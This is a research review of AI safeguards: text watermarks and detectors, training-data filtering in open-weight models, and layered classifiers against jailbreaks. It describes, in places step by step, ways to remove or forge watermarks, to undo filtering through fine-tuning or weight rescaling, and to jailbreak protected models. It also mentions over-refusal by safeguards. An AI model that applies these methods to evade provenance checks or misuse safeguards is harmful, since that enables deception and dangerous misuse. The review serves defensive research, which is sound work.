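Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and model text, which is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a human's text is in the set and the probability that the model's is. TV is 0 if humans and the model write in exactly the same way, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

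A detector flags some set of texts, so the share of machine texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV:

true-positive rate ≤ min( false-positive rate + TV, 1 ).

The area under this limit gives a bound on the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the deletion audits:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

For TV = 0.4, the bound is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.82. Even a detector that reached this bound could catch at most 41% of machine-written texts with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

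The dispute is about how large TV is in practice and whether it shrinks as models improve, not about the mathematics. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that it shrinks because better models imitate people more closely. Their evidence comes from an artificial language, where they could calculate TV exactly, and from estimates for GPT-2 models of different sizes. The GPT-2 models are small, and nobody can measure TV well for long texts.

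They also acknowledge that a watermark can push TV close to 1, since people rarely write text full of green tokens by accident. The bound therefore limits AI-text detectors much more than it limits watermarks, at least until someone paraphrases the marked text. Krishna and colleagues add that the bound does not rule out their database search, which works equally well however human the text looks.

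In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply that a detector often has more than one text to examine. If n texts come independently from the same source, the distance between the two sources rises with n roughly as

TV(n) ≈ 1 − exp( −n × I ),

where I is a positive number that measures how easily the sources can be told apart. However small the difference in a single text, enough texts will reveal it. The number needed grows as 1/TV², so halving the difference means collecting about four times as many texts.

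The two results are compatible, and which one matters depends on how many texts are available. Someone investigating a social media account may have hundreds of posts, while a teacher usually has one essay. The simple formula also assumes that every text comes from the same source, which is false if a person writes some posts and a model writes the rest. Longer texts help detection in much the same way as more texts do, but an attacker can paraphrase every text.

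### The case that strong watermarks are impossible

A better watermark might survive rewriting where the green list fails. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that there is a limit to this too. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without making the text much worse. A weak watermark survives only certain specified changes, such as a small number of edits. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold:

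- The attacker can tell whether an altered text is still as good a response to the prompt.
- The attacker can make random changes that preserve quality often enough, and a long series of these changes can lead to almost any other good response.

To remove a watermark, the attacker has a small model replace a few words, keeps the change if the text is no worse, and repeats. This is a random walk through the good responses to a prompt, and after enough steps the result hardly depends on the starting text. A detector that rarely flags unmarked text can flag only a small share of the good responses, so it will almost certainly miss the final text. The attacker does not need the key, or even to know which watermark the company uses.

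The attack does not have to preserve the meaning of the text, since a student who wants to cheat can hand in a different essay that earns the same grade.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on text from Llama-2-7B. It lowered the average z-score from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list watermark and from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram. They also had GPT-4 compare the original and rewritten texts on a scale from −1 to 1. The average scores were −0.09 and −0.08, only slightly in favor of the originals.

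Both assumptions can fail. The number of steps needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − g), where g is close to 1 if the walk tends to stay near its starting point. Nobody can calculate g for real text, so *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested indirectly whether the walk gets away from its starting point. The researchers took two responses to the same prompt, altered one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which of the two the result came from. With stronger models taking over the hard cases, the models identified the right response in all 4,555 tests, so the altered text could always be traced to its starting point.

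The results also gave little support to the other assumption. The best automatic judge of quality scored 77% against human ratings on a standard accuracy measure (F1). Across three watermarks and several ways of editing, the attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time on average. The rate fell to about 10% when counting only the cases where people found the text still as good.

These results are good evidence that people cannot yet run the attacks the proof describes, but they do not show that any watermark is strong. A text can lose the pattern of word choices that the detector counts and still keep the argument and structure that show where it came from. The 26% is also an average over editing methods, and an attacker would use the most effective one. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, which seems likely for the assumption about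 judging quality.

### Tests from 2026

Newer watermarks still struggle with paraphrasing. In *RMCW* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues compared four watermarks on 500-token texts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at a 1% false-alarm rate. EXP, like SynthID-Text, works through the random draw that selects each token. PRC and their own watermark, RMCW, use error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a message can survive some damage.

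| Watermark | Unaltered text | Synonyms substituted | Paraphrased with DIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.7% | 69.5% | 12.2% |
| EXP | 98.9% | 21.1% | 10.1% |
| PRC | 95.0% | 29.9% | 8.4% |
| RMCW | 99.8% | 86.6% | 8.3% |

RMCW survived word substitutions much better than the others, and it kept a detection rate of 98.1% when the attacker deleted a block of text. This robustness did not help against paraphrasing. The green-list result is far below the 57% that Krishna and colleagues measured with the same paraphraser, even though these texts were longer. The two tests used different models and data, so a survival rate from one test may be a poor guide to the rate in another.

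Other tests also found that rewriting makes watermarks harder to detect, but the size of the effect varied. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) introduces a watermark for models that route each token through a few of many specialized parts. After paraphrasing with Qwen2.5-7B, a detector caught 34.9% of the texts from one such model and 57.0% from another. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that paraphrasing removed every green-list and Unigram mark that its detectors had found, and 58 of 59 SynthID marks. However, the detectors had found only 17% of the Unigram marks and 20% of the SynthID marks before paraphrasing, so these marks were already faint and easy to remove.

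A strict definition of success can also understate how well an attack works. In *Vaporizer*, Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) attacked the Unigram watermark with Pegasus, a small paraphrasing model, and reported a success rate of 23%. They counted a success only when the z-score fell below 0, although detectors normally flag text only at a much higher score. Paraphrasing lowered the average z-score from 8.43 to 0.93. The highest score after paraphrasing was 3.54, so a detector with a threshold of 4 would have missed every paraphrase.

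The named paraphrasers in these tests are much weaker than current models. DIPPER dates from 2023, Pegasus is older, and Qwen2.5-7B is small. An attacker with a 2026 frontier model could probably remove at least as much of the signal with less damage to the text, so the detection rates above are probably upper bounds. However, Gemini and recent Claude models watermark their own output, so rewriting a text with one of them could replace one company's watermark with another's. Krishna and colleagues expected careful attackers to use a private paraphraser for this reason.

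### Watermarks that claim less

Several designers now state limits that earlier work did not. Wang and colleagues write that RMCW is not meant to survive arbitrary changes to a text. In *Look It Up*, Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026) hide an identifying number in texts as short as 127 tokens. They report some resistance to deletions and light paraphrasing, but acknowledge that insertions and stronger rewriting remain a problem.

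Luan, Zhang and colleagues (*VOW*, 2026) restrict their claim further by choosing a user with no reason to attack the watermark. This user is an organization that wants to check its own documents for AI-written text without showing them to the company that holds the key. The watermark is detected in 99.4% of marked 200-token texts, with six false alarms in a million unmarked ones. Paraphrasing substantially weakened every watermark they tested, and they conclude that such checks suit only "relatively intact content".

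By Zhang and colleagues' definition, these are weak watermarks with a stated scope. Paraphrasing does not refute the claims made for them, but it does make them of little use against someone who wants to hide a text's origin.

*SAMark* (2026) presents a watermark intended to survive the rewriting of whole paragraphs, including changes to the order of sentences. *AGMark* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark for models that read images. It reports an AUC of at least 0.886 after five kinds of alteration, including paraphrasing and translation, but tests only static attacks.

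### Removing a mark and forging one

An attacker can remove a watermark so that machine text passes as human, or forge one so that a detector attributes text to a model that did not write it. A watermark can resist one attack and fail against the other, so a claim of robustness should specify which attack it covers.

Sadasivan and colleagues forged a green-list watermark without the key. They queried a watermarked model a million times to estimate its green lists for 181 common English words, then built a tool that helped people write using words from those lists. The detector's AUROC fell from 99.8% to 1.3%, so it almost always rated the forgeries as more likely to be machine text than the model's real output. An attacker has to make the queries only once for each key.

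The database search is even easier to exploit. Someone who wants to accuse a student can ask the model to paraphrase the student's essay. The company then stores the paraphrase, and the original essay matches it. This worked every time in the tests. It works because the search tolerates rewording, which is also what made the search attractive.

Watermarks involve a similar conflict between surviving edits and preventing forgery. If a mark survives light editing, it will also survive when someone adds a "not" to a marked sentence or inserts an insult, and the detector will attribute the altered text to the model. Unigram's fixed list resists editing better than changing lists do, but a forger has less to learn in order to imitate the mark.

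Access to a detector helps both kinds of attacker. Luan and colleagues showed that someone who doesn't know the key but can see a detector's exact results can assemble text that passes as watermarked. This worked on all three green-list detectors they tested, including their own.

Even without an attack, a positive result does not prove that a model wrote the text. Anthropic acknowledges that human writing edited by Claude also carries the mark. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* reports that a SynthID detector flagged 10 of 184 human-written texts (5.4%) after paraphrasing. A school that punished students for positive results would punish some who had only asked for help with their wording.

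### What the EU's marking rules require

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied to providers of generative AI since August 2, 2026. As Nemecek and colleagues summarize it, providers must mark their systems' output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. By that date, about 190 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had signed a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code accepts watermarking as one way to mark content and commits signatories to providing detection systems.

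The Act, as adopted in 2024, requires robust marking only "as far as this is technically feasible", and allows for the limitations of different types of content, the cost, and the state of the art. It sets no figure for how much editing a mark must withstand, so a provider could plausibly comply by using a text watermark that paraphrasing removes. Sadasivan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that watermarking can prevent misuse only if every major model has a watermark, since an attacker can otherwise choose a model without one. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out.

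In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would watermark text from all Claude models released after August 2, using a method based on SynthID-Text, and that users could not turn the watermark off. The company claims only that the mark survives light editing, and it says a complete rewrite removes it. This agrees with published tests of similar watermarks, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that no public tool can test the deployed version. Within a week of the announcement, a program that supposedly removes the mark had gathered more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub, without any published evidence that it worked.

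Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 has a watermark, but outsiders have struggled even to confirm that it is there. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) applied a published test that looks for shifts in word choice after carefully chosen prompts. The test found no watermark in any of ten configurations.

One possible reason is that SynthID-Text does not mark a token if the sequence of tokens just before it has appeared earlier in the text. If the deployed version counts the prompt as part of that text, a test that puts the relevant sequence in the prompt will measure unmarked tokens. Desyatirikov reproduced this failure on an open-weight model but could not establish whether Claude works the same way.

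A redesigned test found a shift on Fable and no comparable shift on two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused some number sequences more often than others. This broke the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the planned result was inconclusive. An unmarked open-weight model also showed a shift of about the same size. Anthropic later began marking those two Claude models, and one of them then showed the same pattern as Fable without any refusals, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation.

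Anthropic has said it will offer a public detector. Researchers could use it to measure how much rewriting the watermark survives, and attackers could use it to check whether their rewriting has removed the watermark.

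## Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the training data

People who run an open-weight model can leave out its watermark or fine-tune away its refusals, because the developer added both to a model that works without them. Filtering the training data leaves an attacker nothing to remove. If the data contained nothing about a subject, the attacker has to train the model on that subject, which should be harder than extracting information the model already contains.

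O'Brien and colleagues published the most thorough public test of this idea in August 2025. Their results made filtering the strongest candidate for a lasting safeguard in open-weight models, but a second team challenged the results in October 2026.

### A filter in two stages

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, varying only the training data between models. The first stage of their filter searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from biology papers in the WMDP forget set. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier reads the remaining documents and selects which to remove.

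The classifier is needed because the word list is imprecise. In one test, the list caught 98% of documents on the target topics, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were on those topics. Running both stages on all the data takes 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

The training data for the strongly filtered model excludes every document that the list flags, 8–9% of the total, without using the classifier. For the weakly filtered model, the classifier is used only on the last 50 billion tokens. This model's general abilities hardly suffered, as it scored 44.7% on MMLU, compared with 45.7% for the unfiltered model, and did slightly better on three other general tests.

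The filter had an advantage because its word list came from the same collection of papers used to write the WMDP test questions. A developer trying to filter out real hazards may have no such collection, and could miss more.

### Why missing knowledge should be harder to restore

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the forget set for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. Circuit breakers on an unfiltered model failed after only a small amount of the same training.

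Safeguards added after training have rarely lasted more than a few hundred steps in outside tests, so this is a large improvement, although the designers ran the test themselves. The number of steps somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because the attack processed 160,000 examples, about two and a half times as many as the 64,000 in the longest attacks on TAR. The safeguard had still not failed when the attack ended at 10,000 steps, so it might have lasted longer.

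The difference probably arises because suppressed knowledge is still in the model's weights, so training on a few facts can bring back many others, as Deeb and Roger found. Training a filtered model on one fact teaches it little about the next, so the attacker's data has to contain most of what the model is to learn.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore expect getting good data to be the attacker's main obstacle. They acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. But building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to collect. In a plainer account of the work, they claim "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness", and hope this is enough against people with little data.

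A University of Oxford press release went further, quoting Stephen Casper, who led the study with Kyle O'Brien, as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". But the model's scores rose during those attempts, and it still had the general biology knowledge that helps in learning specialized biology.

### Information supplied in the prompt

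An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

Circuit breakers largely prevented this, because they disrupt the model whenever it processes text on the topic, wherever the text came from. Adding them to a filtered model also made it more resistant to prompts containing worked examples and to attacks on its activations. The two safeguards cover different weaknesses, but an attacker can get past both by fine-tuning the model to disable the circuit breakers and then supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt. None of the models withstood this combination.

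In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues suggested that this might not matter much, since an attacker who can find the right documents could read them. A year later, O'Brien (2026) withdrew that argument in an online post, calling it a product of the chatbot era. O'Brien can code but still reported getting "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. An agent that can act on a document may be far more useful to an attacker than the document alone.

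Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model (1.7 billion weights) whose developers had filtered toxic and other harmful text out of its training data. It resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered model, and it was easier to jailbreak with examples in the prompt. They explain that answering a virology question requires precise facts from a small number of documents, while insulting someone or agreeing to help with a crime does not. If so, filtering can limit a model's knowledge but is a poor way to control its behavior.

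### The same model with different weights

The challenge came from Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Domenic Rosati had earlier led the work on RepNoise. The paper argues that two versions of a model can give identical answers but withstand different numbers of fine-tuning steps, because that number depends partly on how the weights are written.

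A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Its output is

f = a × b.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of f with respect to that weight. The slope is b for a, and a for b. If a step of size η pushes f upward, a rises by ηb and b rises by ηa, so f rises by about

η × (a² + b²).

With a = 1 and b = 1, the output is 1 and the step raises it by about 2η. With a = 8 and b = 1/8, the output is also 1, but the step raises it by about 64η, 32 times as much. The outputs before the step therefore don't show that the second version learns much faster.

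Large language models contain many such products. Their attention layers, which control how much each token draws on the others, multiply numbers called queries by numbers called keys. Anyone with the weights can scale one set up and the other down by the same factor, without any data or training, and the model's answers stay the same.

Rosati and colleagues did this to the strongly filtered and unfiltered models from the 2025 study. They then fine-tuned each version for 293 steps on 1,172 WMDP biology questions and tested it on 100 other questions. The figures are averages over three runs.

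| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Steps to reach 60% on training questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. Rescaling in the other direction made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, although it had been trained on all the hazardous documents.

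Rosati and colleagues also prove more generally that removing information cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery. Suppose an attacker wants the toy model to output 1. The output is 0 at both (0, 1) and (0, 0), so neither version contains any information about the target. One gradient step of size 1 takes the model from (0, 1) to (1, 1), which gives the correct output, but gradient descent never moves from (0, 0) because both slopes there are zero.

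### How much the rescaling result changes

The proof is sound, and it means that a step count applies only to one attack on one version of the weights. To guarantee resistance, a developer has to show that even the version that can be attacked fastest takes many steps.

The experiment is weaker evidence about filtering itself. The paper's introduction calls the 2025 results "simply artifacts of the parameterization" (the way the weights are written), but the evidence better supports a later passage that limits the conclusion to "these runs and budget".

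The most important missing test is to rescale the unfiltered model so that it learns faster too. Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model but compared it with an unfiltered one they had not sped up. If the same treatment also speeds up the unfiltered model, the gap could reappear. By their own argument, the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each.

Accuracy on the training questions is also weak evidence of biology knowledge, because a model can memorize answers. On the held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, though 100 questions are too few to establish whether that gap is real. The filtered model's score of 54% is no higher than some models get on WMDP biology when given only the answer options. Training on more than a thousand of these questions could teach a model to guess the same way. Rosati and colleagues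 did not report separate results for the questions that are harder to guess.

The attack also used 1,172 questions instead of the original's 160,000 examples from scientific papers, so it covers only the early part of learning and does not directly test the gap that remained after 305 million tokens. The three runs differed only in the order of the questions. Rosati and colleagues used plain gradient descent, while many people fine-tune with optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step for each weight. If both weights in the toy model move by the same fixed amount, the advantage of (8, 1/8) falls from 32 times to about 4 times, so rescaling could still help an attacker with such an optimizer, but probably less.

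O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly. Either team could largely settle the dispute by repeating the long attack on both models, with the best rescaling and step size for each, and testing them on questions whose answers are hard to guess. Until someone does, the evidence that filtering keeps knowledge out of a model is stronger than the evidence that it withstands any particular number of attack steps.

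### Restoring the missing data for under $80

A study of protein models tested what happens when the attacker already has the excluded data. These models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers often publish the weights, and some have left viral sequences out of the training data as a precaution.

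*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering mainly reduced performance on viral proteins, and its effect grew with model size. The score measures how closely a model's ranking of mutations by their effects matches the ranking from laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the gain was almost the same either way.

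Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most $79 of computing time and less than 0.5% of the number of tokens used in the original training. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Each result comes from a single training run.

O'Brien and colleagues never expected filtering to withstand unlimited good data, so the study does not contradict them. But it shows how much their argument depends on that data being scarce, and most protein sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that an attacker with a suitable dataset could reverse the filter on the 2025 language models for under $100. They base that estimate on the price of the original attack, which did not fully reverse the filter, so the true cost could be higher, though it would have to be many times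 higher to deter a well-funded group.

### Suppressing a subject throughout training

Developers could also use the removed documents to train the model against the subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in. They filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical of those documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

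Resistance here is the number of tokens of medical text an attacker needs to make the model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model does. The table gives the results in millions of tokens, with RMU applied to the filtered model after training.

| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
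| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Gradient ascent is easy to undo when applied to a finished model, but here it made the largest model about 20 times as resistant as filtering alone did, with little effect on general text. Performance on biology, the closest subject that the model was meant to keep, fell somewhat more than with filtering alone.

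But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the amount used to train the model. The figures for filtering alone are also very low compared with the 2025 result, in which filtered models still lagged after 305 million tokens. The models here were smaller, and the measure was different. A model can probably learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it can answer hard questions about them.

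The objection by Rosati and colleagues applies here too. Glarou and Jaggi made their comparison fairer by using the fastest step size and schedule they found for each model, but they did not try rescaling the weights. Their experiments do not show whether suppression left less medical knowledge in the model or left the weights in a form that learns slowly. No outside group has published a test yet.

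### Filtering in a released model

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has roughly three trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in the 2025 study. Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company had reduced the model's hacking ability and planned to publish the weights by November 4. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot had removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks.

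On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. Its failure rate doubled, but it still did better than Moonshot's previous model. Hacking may be harder to filter out than virology because it draws heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The published figures do not include results from a fine-tuning attack.

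O'Brien called the results "pretty weak" and worried that headlines about the filtering would hide this. In the same online post, O'Brien wrote that filtering alone is "insufficient" for open-weight models and that the 2025 paper may have painted "a too rosy picture". O'Brien argued that aggressive filtering might work for a time, but not as models become more capable. The protein and medical experiments found that the missing knowledge was harder to restore in larger models, but neither tested what happens when the information is supplied in the prompt, which more capable models are likely to use better. O'Brien wants developers to find ways to stop a model both from learning a dangerous subject and from reasoning about it using documents, and expects this to need new science, not just more of the known techniques.

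## Layered classifiers on hosted models, and why they have held up better

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can run other programs alongside the model, so it does not have to rely on what the model has learned or refuses to do. If someone gets past those programs, the company can change them the next day.

One classifier can read each request before the model answers, and another can read the reply as the model writes it and cut it off partway. Probes can check the model's activations with almost no extra compute. The company hosting the model can also search its logs for users who keep setting off the classifiers, ban their accounts, and retrain the classifiers on any attack that worked.

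Extra layers help only if they fail on different attacks. Two classifiers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same ones. An attacker will look for inputs that get past both. Four of the twelve safeguards that Nasr and colleagues bypassed in 2025 were detectors placed next to a model, so adding one does not guarantee protection.

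### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic published the best-documented system of this type in January 2025, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025). The researchers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allows high-school chemistry and blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and replies for every category. The researchers translate and reword these examples, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on the results. To cover a new threat, they edit the list and generate new examples.

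The output classifier makes a new prediction at every token. Let p(t) be its estimate, after reading the first t tokens, of the probability that the whole reply is harmful. The reply gets through only if

maximum over t of p(t) < threshold,

so an attacker has to keep the estimate low from the first token to the last. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless replies.

Sharma and colleagues aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as methods that reliably get detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. They reason that an untrained person needs correct answers to a long series of questions and cannot check them. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their most successful tester. For ten steps, the chance of getting every answer is 0.6¹⁰, or about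 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. A patient attacker could also combine several methods.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by this goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. His objection is strongest where a single answer could do serious harm.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so they usually describe it as "over 3,000" hours.

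An answer counted as a success if an automatic grader found at least half as much harmful detail in it as in answers from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions, but nine met it on more than six. When the grader required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five.

One report had seemed to succeed completely because a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers, which had worked, but a real attacker would still have received the answers.

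The prototype was also unusable as a product, because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic then built a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On a prepared set of jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The 3,000 hours and the 0.38-point increase, which summaries often cite together, come from different systems, and the second system had faced only static attacks.

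A public challenge followed in February 2025, in which participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four $55,000 in total.

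The conditions favored the attackers in two ways. They learned immediately from a grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to build a weapon would have to find that out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a real service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and patched the weaknesses those users found.

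### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks found in further testing. Some scattered a harmful request through harmless material. Others had the model disguise its reply, sometimes so that it made sense only when read with the prompt, which the output classifier was not given. These attacks made the model less useful, by varying amounts. On a set of graduate-level science questions, one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 49% and another to 32.3%.

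Anthropic's first remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. It worked better but cost 50% more. To save money, the company then had a small classifier screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. If the two cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange, and the first passes on a share q, then

average cost = c₁ + q × c₂.

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic, for an average of 0.43 × c₂. In the final version, a probe replaced the small classifier. A probe takes a weighted sum of activations the model has already computed, using learned weights, so c₁ is close to zero. It passed on 5.5% of traffic, which reduced average compute to about 0.055 × c₂, an eighth of the previous figure.

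For suspicious exchanges, the system combines both opinions:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

On jailbreak attempts, the probe's judgments correlated less with the large classifier's than the small classifier's judgments did. This makes the probe a more useful second layer than the small classifier, because an attack that gets past either the probe or the large classifier is less likely to get past the other.

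Outside testers, working for rewards, attacked all four designs, this time with eight questions. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Cost is relative to the earlier design.

| Design | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks in the reward program | Cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
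|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The zero for the third design is misleading on its own. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the reward program did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

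The final design survived an estimated 1,736 hours of attack, but it also had the fewest attempts. If testers had found serious weaknesses in it at the same rate as in the first design, its 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The results therefore suggest that it is more robust than the first design, but they provide hardly any evidence that it is more robust than the third. The savings are much better established, although the often-quoted fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% compares two different measurements, and the earlier design in the table refused only 0.073%.

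Working scientists are also refused more often than the averages suggest. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions, and the 2026 probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

### Measuring the effort needed for a break

Government testers have found similar progress. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long. The first jailbreak worked on 98% of requests and the second on 89%.

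The comparison covers one pair of models and one kind of misuse. Part of the gap exists because a publicly known attack worked on the first model, while the second required a new attack. Xander Davies of AISI called expert time "a pretty rough metric" in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). Seven hours is less than a full working day for one specialist, although AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

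AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and in February 2026 it announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that had also tested some of Anthropic's classifiers, measures robustness in dollars. For their July 2026 comparison, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an expert. They tried each on a few harmful requests and kept only the promising ones for larger tests. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, or cyber. An attacker who searches in this way spends roughly

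price per attempt × attempts per attack tested × attacks tested before one works.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

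The two low figures are what the testers spent on average for each universal jailbreak they found. A second method accounts for near-duplicate attacks and the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable. It gives $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found nothing on either model. The choice of method changes the exact prices but not the order of the models.

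The $14,200 figure, by contrast, comes from searches that found no working attack. If n random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that the share of such attacks that would work is below about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, that limit is 0.3%, so an attacker should expect to test at least 333 more to find one that works. Timm and colleagues convert this kind of limit into a dollar cost. They report the same $14,200 for every model and domain where the search found nothing, including Grok on biology, so the figure mostly reflects how far they searched and can't be used to rank Claude against GPT.

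The result also does not apply to attackers who search differently. Timm and colleagues used only static attacks, and they note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. FAR.AI accordingly calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health" in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

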